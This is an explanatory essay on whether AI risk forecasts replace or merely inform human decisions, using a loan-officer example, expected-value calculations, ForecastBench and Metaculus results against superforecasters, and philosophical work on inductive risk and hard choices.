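# Do AI forecasts replace human decisions, or only narrow the options?

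## Forecasts, decisions and the two views

Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use software that estimates how likely an event is, such as a borrower defaulting or a patient getting worse. A person usually still signs the refusal letter or the discharge form, but people disagree about whether that person has made the decision. On one view, relying on the estimate replaces a human choice with the machine's output. On the other, the estimate only informs the choice or narrows the options, and a person still chooses. The answer affects who is responsible when things go wrong and how much control people keep as the estimates improve.

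Suppose a bank's scoring model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 14%, and the bank officer reviewing the application refuses the loan. The question is whether the officer or the model made the decision.

Someone who holds the replacement view would point out how little the officer contributed. She did not calculate the 14%, cannot reconstruct it, and has no estimate of her own to compare it with. She would have approved the loan if the model had returned 6%, and a colleague given the same 14% would also have refused it. The outcome depends on the number and not on which officer reads it, so the refusal can be fully explained without mentioning her. She also has an incentive to follow the model, because she will have to explain herself if she lends at 14% and the borrower defaults, but nobody will ask her to explain a refusal. The better the model's record, the less reason she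 has to second-guess it.

A defender of the narrowing view would argue that a 14% chance of default is an estimate of what would happen if the bank lent, and doesn't settle whether it should lend. Someone has to judge that 14% is too high, and the model's output doesn't include that judgment. The loan officer had the power to approve the loan, and she and the bank are accountable for the refusal. Similarly, a surgeon who reads a scan before operating still makes the decision to operate. Even if the bank had told its officers to refuse everyone above a set figure, people at the bank would have chosen that figure. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a version of this argument in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

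To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. The replacement view concerns what determined the outcome in this case, and the narrowing view concerns what choices the forecast leaves open. Both could be right about the same refusal, because the 14% forecast left the officer a choice and the officer did not use it. How much choice it left depends on some distinctions that people blur in everyday talk about "AI decisions".

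### The terms, applied to the loan

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an outcome is, with or without a condition. The 14% is conditional because an applicant can only default if the bank lends. It is also a *risk score*, which is a forecast about one person or case.

An *option* is a course of action that the person choosing could take. The officer could lend or refuse, but she might also be able to lend half the sum, ask for a guarantor or charge more interest. Each of these needs its own forecast, because the risk on 10,000 over five years differs from the risk on 5,000 over two. A bank that runs its model only on the loan as requested has no figures for the alternatives, and an officer who looks only at the screen may never think of them.

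A *valuation* is how good or bad someone considers each possible outcome, and different parties can value the same outcome differently. The bank loses money if the applicant defaults and almost nothing if it refuses her the loan, but the refusal may end a business she had planned for years.

A person makes a *decision* when they settle on one option and could have settled on another. The two views disagree mostly about that last condition. The officer could have approved the loan in the sense that her job allowed it, but whether she could have in any fuller sense depends on her information, her time and what her manager would have said.

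A *recommendation* is an output that names an option to take, such as "refuse". It contains a valuation, because getting from a probability to "refuse" requires some view of how bad a default is compared with lost interest. A *shortlist* is the subset of options or candidates that a system passes on to a human. If the bank's software forwarded only ten of a hundred applications, the officer would be choosing among those ten, and possibly nobody would have considered the other ninety.

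A program can show "14%", "high risk" and "refuse" for the same applicant. The percentage is a forecast and "refuse" is a recommendation. "High risk" is harder to classify because it reads like a forecast, but somebody chose the percentage at which risk becomes high, probably with refusals in mind.

### One forecast, two lenders

The standard way to combine a forecast with a valuation is the expected-value rule. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

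Suppose a lender gains G if the borrower repays and loses L if the borrower defaults, and let p be the probability of default. Refusing brings in nothing and costs nothing. Then:

Expected value of lending = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Lending beats refusing when this is above zero, that is, when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives G > p × (G + L), and so the lender should lend when

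p < G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk. Here are two lenders who receive the same forecast of 14%:

| | Gain on repayment | Loss on default | Break-even risk | Expected value of lending at 14% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 200 | 1,800 | 200 / 2,000 = 10% | 172 − 252 = −80 | Refuse |
| Second lender | 400 | 1,600 | 400 / 2,000 = 20% | 344 − 224 = +120 | Lend |

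The two lenders agree on the applicant's risk of default but reach opposite decisions, because a default costs the first lender nine times what a repayment earns and the second only four times. A more accurate model would not make their decisions match, since neither lender is wrong about the risk.

The rule's simplifications are themselves value judgments. It treats refusing a loan as worth zero, but a bank can use the money elsewhere. If the first lender could earn a safe 50 that way, lending would have to earn more than 50 on average, and the break-even risk would fall to (200 − 50) / 2,000, or 7.5%. The rule also assumes that only the average outcome matters. That is reasonable for a bank with thousands of loans, but much less so for someone lending her savings to a cousin, for whom losing 1,800 might be far more than nine times as bad as gaining 200 is good. She can still use the formula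 if she replaces the sums of money with numbers for how much each outcome matters to her, but a model that predicts defaults won't supply those numbers.

Accuracy matters most near the break-even point. If the applicant's true risk is 12%, the first lender's model is off by two points, but the error costs the lender nothing because refusal is still the right decision. If the true risk is 9%, the lender gives up an expected gain of 20 by refusing.

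This arithmetic supports the narrowing view's main premise, that a forecast cannot produce a decision until someone adds a valuation. But it does not show that the officer added that valuation. The finance department may have set G and L in a policy two years ago, and once they are fixed, the 14% forecast leads to refusal by calculation alone. It is then quite plausible that the officer's decision has been replaced, though hard to argue that the forecast replaced it by itself.

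### Why the question is pressing now

Credit scoring and the puzzle about the loan officer are both decades old, but machines can now supply usable forecasts on a wider range of questions. The Straits Times reported in October 2026, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that hedge funds were the quickest to buy AI forecasts. It also reported that Mantic, a forecasting company, was giving a large American firm likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and had worked for the British government. Dan Schwarz, who has a commercial interest in AI forecasting as co-founder of the rival company FutureSearch, told the paper that by 2030 people would look back on their present decision-making as "complete Stone Age thinking". Researchers tend to use the vocabulary of the narrowing view. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, calls forecasts "essential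 inputs into informed decision-making".

The main evidence on how good AI forecasts are comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Every two weeks the Institute releases questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from statistical series, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are "market" questions, which come from platforms where people bet on or predict events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

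Forecasters answer with probabilities, and the basic measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 14% forecast of default scores 0.02 if the borrower repays and 0.74 if the borrower defaults, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions. Since March 2026 it has published the results on a scale where, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

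Language models are compared with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the first results, Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001). By October 2025 the gap had shrunk, with adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues projected that language models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that the gap was 0.017 in January 2026.

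In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, the best of them, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These values do not rule out equal accuracy, but that is weaker than showing it, and values around 0.15 leave room for a modest human lead. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

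The human data in the comparison are old and limited. In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the benchmark's published data, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. The latest systems have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment, and the Institute concedes that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

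*Not So Fast*, published within weeks by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim. It argues that the 2024 group worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. It also argues that the questions are unlike those decision-makers bring to the company. One of the "market" questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can resolve from climate data. Finally, it cites the Institute's own finding that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that had led the AI field in 2025, had mostly copied the market prices in its prompt, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and those prices.

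Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but its point about the baseline is sound, and its point about copying has some independent support. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price that forecasters received along with each question. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably did better. The Institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, little better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned about 70.9. But the superforecasters also had the price, and only they and Cassi's system came close to demonstrably beating it, so the copying does not by itself favour the machines in the comparison. It does suggest that some of what is counted as machine forecasting repeats the pooled judgement of human bettors.

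Comparing humans and AI on the same questions over the same period would avoid the problem of the old baseline, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs something close to this. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the humans had led by about 20 points. Good Judgment does not accept this comparison as a substitute, insisting in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters, whose method depends on teams. But two comparisons with different designs now suggest rough equality. Hindustan Times also reported, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, that AI systems took first, second and fifth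 place in September in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest.

The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford (2026) wrote in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the Institute was still gathering human forecasts. No results appear to have come out by early December.

For the loan officer, or a minister reading a briefing, the relevant comparison is probably between AI and ordinary forecasters, rather than the world's best. Harford gives the superforecasters 68.9 on the Institute's scale and the best specialised AI systems 68.8, against 62.8 for ordinary human forecasters. Most people who sign off on decisions are presumably nearer to the ordinary figure. When such a person departs from a forecast because she thinks the number is wrong, she will often make things worse, unless she has information that the system lacks. She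 can still depart from it because she weighs the outcomes differently, which forecasting scores don't measure.

These contests also leave out much of what a decision needs. Nearly all of the evidence concerns whether something will happen, but choosing between options takes conditional forecasts, such as how likely a borrower is to default if we lend the full amount or only half. In the original ForecastBench set, AI systems gave joint probabilities for pairs of events, from which conditional probabilities can be calculated by division, but the human forecasters got none of these questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an autumn 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on conversations at the Institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts at the Institute still thought the systems were behind the top superforecasters.

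Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. In the post's election example, a bad economy may be more likely if the Democrats win, simply because a bad economy helps them win. A voter could not learn from this what electing them would do. A lender can make the same mistake. If borrowers on expensive loans default more often, it may be because only desperate people accept the terms. Their default rate would then be a poor guide to how a higher interest rate would affect a particular applicant.

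## Can predicting be separated from valuing?

The usual defence of the narrowing view is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Settling on an option takes a forecast of what each option would lead to and a valuation of those outcomes.
2. The machine supplies only the forecast.
3. So a human supplies the valuation, and a human still decides.

The conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises, because the person who supplied the valuation may not be the officer who signs. A defender can accept this and still claim that people made the choice at some point in the process. The premises are more open to dispute. Critics of the first say that some decisions require more than a forecast and a valuation, and critics of the second say that forecasts already contain valuations.

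### Why cheap forecasts might make judgment more valuable

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) makes the best-known version of the argument. It uses "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. Its example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knew that the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief, and it can't learn either amount from a better fraud detector.

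*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, a 2016 post on the economics blog Digitopoly, was an early argument that demand for human judgment rises when prediction gets cheaper, because judgment complements prediction as ink complements printers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works in the 2019 model. Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. The standard treatment is worth 60 to her in either case. An operation is worth either 100 or 0, depending on her condition and how much its side effects would trouble her. Before anyone judges what the operation is worth to her, 100 and 0 are equally likely for each condition. A perfect test would reveal her condition, and judgment, which takes no effort in this example, would reveal what the operation is worth to her in each condition.

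| What the patient has | Expected value of her best choice |
|---|---|
| Neither test nor judgment | 60 |
| Test only | 60 |
| Judgment only | 70 |
| Both | 80 |

The test alone doesn't help her, because the operation is worth 50 on average whichever condition she has, so she stays with the standard treatment. With judgment alone, she has the operation only when she finds that it would be worth 100 in both conditions, which happens a quarter of the time. With both the test and judgment, she has the operation whenever it is worth 100 for the condition she actually has, which is half the time. Adding the test to judgment therefore raises the average value of her treatment by 10.

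In the full model, judgment takes time, which limits the result. If judgment is too slow, people skip it and the prediction is wasted. If it is quick enough that people would think through every possibility even without a prediction, a prediction partly replaces judgment, because people no longer have to consider situations that won't arise.

The same economists also argue that prediction creates decisions where there were none. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) gives the example of clothing companies that cannot foresee demand, and so make too much and sell off the surplus. A company with good forecasts could decide how much to make. But they define a decision as choosing an action on the basis of a prediction, and a computer that refuses every applicant above 10% does that too, even though the only person who exercised judgment is the one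 who chose the 10%.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are more guarded in their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), where they divide judgment into two kinds. "Opportunity judgment" is noticing that something could be started or improved, and in their model better tools always make it more valuable. "Payoff judgment" is knowing what to do once the situation is clear, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis. Better tools don't always raise its value, because a doctor with a diagnostic program puts less effort into the diagnosis herself, and the gain disappears if her effort falls too far.

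This argument is about how much judgment is worth, and it doesn't show whether the person who signs off on a decision will exercise any. The 2019 model also assumes that only humans can judge, on the ground that no AI at the time could work out what people value. That assumption is most of what a defence of the narrowing view needs to prove.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the cost of being wrong

Long before machine learning, philosophers of science argued over whether the second premise was true of scientists. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want far better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of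 a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of error in going beyond the evidence.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let decision-makers judge how bad each kind of error would be. He also thought that scientists could not do otherwise, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes, and no single standard of evidence suits them all. For example, the two lenders received the same 14% forecast and reached opposite decisions. If the bank's model had reported "will default" or "will repay" instead, either label would have suited only one of them.

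Jeffrey's scientist does what the second premise says a machine does. But Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that probability and not some other. If she reports 14%, she has decided that she has looked at enough evidence and analysed it well enough, and that decision still depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief in something is different from accepting a further claim about that degree.

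For a human scientist, this may be a stand-off. With a scoring model, Jeffrey seems right about the individual number, since the program calculates 14% for an applicant without anyone deciding whether to accept that figure. Rudner's point applies earlier, when somebody at the bank decides that the model is accurate enough to use, because the accuracy it needs depends on what happens to the people it gets wrong.

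In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) found such choices much earlier in research. In one of her cases, on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while not counting them risks leaving the public exposed. These choices are already in the data by the time anyone calculates a probability. Douglas later argued that values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence.

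Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) examines how scientific advisers report their beliefs. Advisers have to fit what they believe into a format that others can use, such as the verbal scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. When a belief doesn't fit neatly, the adviser has to choose which way to err. The same choice arises when a program turns percentages into "low", "medium" and "high".

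The main defence of Jeffrey's side since then is Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). Betz argues that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, by giving ranges, stating assumptions or saying only that something is possible. The consequences of error then no longer matter in practice. This works, but the hedged claim may be of little use. "Between 5% and 30%" is safer than "14%", but a lender with a 10% cut-off can do almost nothing with it.

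### Where valuations enter a machine's forecast

Even when no one has picked a forecast to steer the listener, developers make value judgments in at least four choices: what to predict, which data to use, how to weight errors and where to set the cut-offs.

The target is whatever the model predicts, and the standard example of a bad target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that gave them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme.

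Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted reasonably well how much each patient's care would cost, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The developers had used cost as a stand-in for need, so the scores understated Black patients' needs. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which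 reduced this bias by 84%.

Whether cost was the right target to predict depended on what the programme was for. If everyone agreed that it was for the sickest patients, choosing cost was a factual mistake, because cost is a poor measure of illness. But for an insurer trying to save money, cost would have been a sensible target. The choice between these purposes was built into the software before hospitals used it. Doctors could also refer patients whose scores were too low for automatic entry, but the study found that their choices corrected only a small part of the bias. People had chosen the target, but hospital staff who took the score for a measure of need were applying a value judgement that they had not made.

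The data raise the same problem that Douglas found in the rat slides. A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. The developers of its lending model have to either leave out the applicants it refused or assume how they would have done. If the assumption is too pessimistic, the bank will keep refusing people who would have repaid, and if it is too optimistic, the bank will lose money. The evidence can't show which assumption is right, because the bank never made those loans.

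The weighting of errors is easier to specify precisely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares ways of accounting for how much each kind of error matters. In one, developers train a model to give calibrated probabilities, and each user then applies their own cut-off. For a lender, the best cut-off is the risk of default at which a loan breaks even.

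The alternative is to build the costs into training, by penalising the model more for one kind of error. If q is the true probability of default, and the developers give defaults w times the weight of repayments, the model's best output is no longer q but

w × q / (w × q + 1 − q)

The first lender loses nine times as much from a default as it gains from a repayment. With w = 9, a true risk of 14% becomes 1.26 / 2.12, or 59%. The second lender loses four times as much, and with w = 4 the same applicant's figure is 39%. Both lenders can now use a 50% cut-off and reach the same decisions as before. But an officer who read "59%" as the chance of default would overestimate the risk by a factor of about four, because the figure also includes her employer's valuation of defaults and repayments.

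Anyone who knew the weight could convert 59% back into 14%, so no information is lost in this idealised case. Gans points out that in practice developers also limit a model's complexity, which pulls its outputs towards the middle. Changing the weights then changes which differences between people the model picks up. If applicants with risks of 5% and 15% get nearly the same score, no cut-off chosen later can separate them.

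Gans proves that, for anyone who maximises expected value, training a model to give honest probabilities and applying the penalties for different errors afterwards is at least as good as building the penalties into training, whatever they are. The proof requires, roughly, that building in the penalties makes extra information less useful to the training process, and he shows that some common weightings break this condition. The proof also assumes that users can apply the right cut-off. If they find probabilities hard to work with, a model with the penalties built in can work better for them.

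So the second premise can be nearly true of a machine if its developers report plain probabilities, say exactly what the target is and leave the cut-offs to the user. Some choices remain even then. Many scoring rules, including the Brier score, reward honest probabilities, but Gans notes that the choice among them can still affect what a model learns. The cut-off is the easiest choice to keep out of the forecast, but a display that colours everything above 10% red sets one for the user.

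### Choices that a forecast and a valuation do not settle

The first premise comes from expected-value reasoning, which assumes that the person choosing can say how good each outcome would be. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks what AI can contribute when that assumption fails. To make the case as favorable to AI as possible, he supposes that it draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist and that its users are rational.

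In what he calls easy choices, which need not be trivial, a person can in principle rank the options. AI helps a great deal with these choices by finding options, improving probability estimates and saving time.

For hard choices, however, Villiger follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par". Neither is better, but they are not equally good either, because they differ too much in kind for a coin toss to be an appropriate way to choose. His example is someone deciding between becoming a physician to help people and becoming a philosopher to seek truth. She may know all the relevant facts and care about both values without either career being better. On Chang's account, she can then commit to one and thereby give herself a new reason for it.

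According to Villiger, a conversation with an AI system can help her find such a reason, even if the system puts it into words, as long as she recognises the reason and adopts it. But if she follows a suggestion merely because the system made it, she has not committed to anything, and the suggestion has settled the choice as a coin toss would. He also sees a danger in software that infers preferences from behaviour. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as if she had always preferred it. The software could then present her choice as a settled preference when it was hers to decide.

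In a transformative choice, a person cannot value the outcome until she has lived through it, and the choice may change what she values. The usual example, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, is having a first child. Villiger gives several reasons to doubt that an AI system could make up for the missing experience by learning from millions of parents how such lives turn out.

One problem is measurement. The numbers in expected-value theory have no natural zero or unit, like temperatures in Fahrenheit or Celsius. To convert between those two scales, we need two points that we can locate on both, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Nobody has two such points for converting another parent's "80" to the chooser's own scale. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", avoid some of this problem, but people may mean different things by them.

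Personal data do not solve the problem either. A system might record how many baby videos someone watches, but it would have to generalise from other people to infer how she would value parenthood. It could instead rely on patterns in her own past, but none of those concern being a parent. Even if the prediction were perfect, she would still have to decide how much weight to give her present values against those she would later acquire, which is not a factual question.

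If this is right, the two kinds of case affect the narrowing view differently. When options are on a par, even a perfect forecast and a clear sense of what matters don't settle the choice. Only the person can settle it, which is more than the narrowing view requires. In a transformative choice, though, the person has no valuation ready to add, so the argument's picture of a machine that supplies probabilities and a person who supplies values describes neither the machine nor the person well.

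Both ideas are controversial. Villiger himself lists rival explanations of hard choices, including the possibility that we are ignorant of some relevant fact, in which case more information could settle the choice. One could also object that people often reasonably rely on others' experience, and that a reliable prediction of how satisfied they will be is worth having even without an explanation. Most institutional decisions are also easy ones in Villiger's sense. A bank can rank lending against refusing, so parity is no reason to give the loan officer a special role.

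### Reasoning against the data

Another objection to the first premise concerns the forecast itself. In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, Felin and Sako argue that some of the most important decisions require people to disregard what the data indicate. They write that AI systems learn from the past and so favour what has worked before, whereas humans can form a theory that the evidence does not yet support and then run experiments to produce that evidence.

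Felin and Sako's main example is Airbnb. In the mid-2000s, investors and hotel experts saw no reason to expect travellers to stay in strangers' homes. The founders believed that people would if someone solved the problem of trust, and they built a platform with ratings to test this. Felin and Sako also cite research which found that venture capitalists who rely on data analysis tend to choose companies that resemble earlier ones and are less likely to become major successes. Another study found that disagreement among expert judges was the best predictor of a start-up's eventual value.

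Part of their case is now outdated. They cited language models' failures on simple puzzles, such as how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister. They also cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which humans were well ahead of o3, a model that OpenAI unveiled in December 2024. Later models solve most of the original puzzles in that set. The best AI forecasting systems also now roughly match superforecasters, so training on the past does not prevent a system from forecasting new events.

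A stronger defence of prediction is that we know about Airbnb because it succeeded, while many founders who ignored the same kind of evidence failed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that someone can be right to trust her own judgment over a model's and still turn out wrong, because outcomes involve chance. By the same logic, someone can be wrong to ignore a forecast and get lucky. When researchers compare statistical predictions with those of human experts over many cases, the statistical predictions are usually as accurate or more so.

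An investor can also back an unlikely idea without disputing the forecast. Suppose she puts 1 million into a start-up that has a 95% chance of failing but would return 40 million if it succeeded. Her expected return is 2 million, so she should invest even though the company will probably fail. Much of what looks like defying the data may be a sound valuation of a long shot. If disagreement among judges predicts success, a model could use that disagreement as data.

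These replies don't account for how the Airbnb founders came up with their plan. Somebody had to think of letting hosts and guests rate each other before anyone could ask whether ratings would make people willing to rent rooms from strangers. A forecasting system could have estimated the plan's chance of success once the plan existed. The first premise leaves out this earlier step because it starts from a list of options. Villiger's own account of a rational decision is fuller, since it begins with beliefs about what the options are and what each could lead to.

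This is close to what Agrawal and colleagues mean by opportunity judgment, and they too see a human advantage here. In *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), the most able people specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their lead over AI is greatest, though Agrawal and colleagues claim this only for the short run. Machines already do some of this work. Villiger mentions systems that propose new drug candidates, which laboratories must then test, and Agrawal and colleagues treat generative AI as supplying some of both kinds of judgment. A person who asks generative AI what she could do, and then how likely each plan is to work, gets more from it than the second premise allows.

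## When a forecast settles the choice

Founders have to think up their own options. A loan officer usually has two, and her bank has often told her how to choose between them. A forecast leaves her nothing to decide when three conditions hold:

- The options are fixed, for example to lend the sum requested or to refuse.
- Someone has already put the valuation into a threshold rule, such as "refuse if the risk of default is above 10%".
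- The officer knows nothing relevant that the model did not take into account, or she isn't allowed to use what she knows.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains why nobody can beat the right rule when these conditions hold. He revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 argument that statistical formulas predict people's behaviour at least as well as clinicians do, provided that there are few possible outcomes, both have the same data and we judge them on their average results. In his proof, Recht groups people whose data are identical. Suppose 200 applicants look exactly alike on paper and 28 of them, or 14%, will default. Anyone with only those data has no basis for treating them differently. The first lender gains 200 from each repaid loan and loses 1,800 on each default, so lending to them all would lose 16,000, and refusing them all is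 better. An officer who picked out 50 of them on instinct would lose 4,000 on average.

This calculation uses only the default rate and the payoffs. Recht calls the result "metrical determinism" because choosing how to score outcomes already determines the best action.

Extra information changes the answer. Suppose 50 of the 200 have signed employment contracts, which the model doesn't use, and only two of those 50 will default. Lending to them earns 48 × 200 − 2 × 1,800, or 6,000. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the 90%.

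Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he wanted to count how often they were right when they departed from the formula, and to ignore them if the formula did better. Recht cites a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000) that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. Such evidence could reasonably lead a bank to forbid its officers to depart from the rule, though it would then also give up the 6,000. Recht also calls the contest rigged, because someone has already reduced the problem to a few possible answers and machine-readable data. Meehl himself thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

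### Who decided, if the officer did not

When an officer applies the 10% rule to a 14% forecast, whoever set the threshold has made the choice. If the bank's finance department had set it at 15%, the applicant would have got her loan with the same forecast.

It is less clear that the finance department decided this applicant's case. Suppose two teachers both set a pass mark of 50, one before the exam and the other after marking the papers, when she knows which pupil got 48. The pupil with 48 fails either way, but the first teacher has only made a policy, while the second has decided to fail a particular pupil. The finance department is like the first teacher, because it set the cut-off for borrowers in general, two years before this applicant applied. It is probably most accurate to say that people at the bank decided on a policy and nobody decided her case. This is enough for someone who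 claims only that a human choice lies behind the refusal, but not for an applicant who expected a person to weigh her circumstances.

Rules that leave officials no discretion are much older than machine learning. A tax credit, for example, may depend on fixed income limits. In that case, though, legislators chose income as the criterion. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, distinguish software that applies an existing rule from software that develops the rule from past data. A finance department that sets a cut-off for a machine-learning score chooses how much risk to accept, but the developers' choices and patterns in the data determine what makes an applicant risky. Wang and colleagues argue that government agencies often don't realise that they are delegating policy-making when they buy such a system.

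Sometimes it is hard to tell who decided how much risk is acceptable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a widely circulated table that converts scores on the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool, into recommendations about release. It is unclear where the table's thresholds came from. A budget can also set a threshold. If a bank has money for 60 loans and lends to the 60 safest applicants, whether a 14% risk of default is too high depends on who else applied.

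A threshold can also imply a different valuation when an institution adopts it from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, and that the thresholds therefore lead to too much detention. Similarly, if a lender's model overstated every risk tenfold, a 10% cut-off would reject applicants whose true risk was just over 1%. Rejecting them makes sense only if a default costs about 99 times what a repayment earns, which perhaps nobody at the bank believes.

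Policies can be easier to trace and debate. Wang and colleagues give the example of the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials ranked groups of people, though they could have ranked individuals by predicted risk of death. Risk still influenced the order, since older people came earlier. Health workers came early partly because they had put themselves in danger for others, a reason that a forecast of deaths leaves out. The public could understand the categories and argue about them.

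### Umbrellas and rain dances

Even when the options and the valuation are fixed, the forecast may predict the wrong thing. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. But deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain, which a weather forecast doesn't show.

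They express the difference with a payoff function π(X, Y), where X is the action and Y is the outcome. A change in the action changes the payoff in two ways:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which can depend on the outcome. An umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so we need to predict Y to work out its value. The second term is the effect of the action on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so their second term is zero. Rain dances have no direct value in this example, so their first term is zero and their value depends entirely on their effect on rain. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the payoff function is known, so the valuation is already settled.

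They include lending in their list of prediction problems. This is reasonable if the bank can only accept or refuse a loan on fixed terms, because it knows what happens if it refuses and needs to predict only the risk of default if it lends. But Wang and colleagues point out that a bank that also chooses the interest rate or the repayment options needs to know how these affect default.

The same problem arises when an institution decides whom to help. Suppose a bank can send a debt adviser to one of two borrowers. The first has a 30% risk of default, which the adviser would reduce to 28%. The second has a 14% risk, which the adviser would reduce to 6%. A ranking by risk favours the first borrower, but the adviser would reduce the second borrower's risk by four times as many percentage points.

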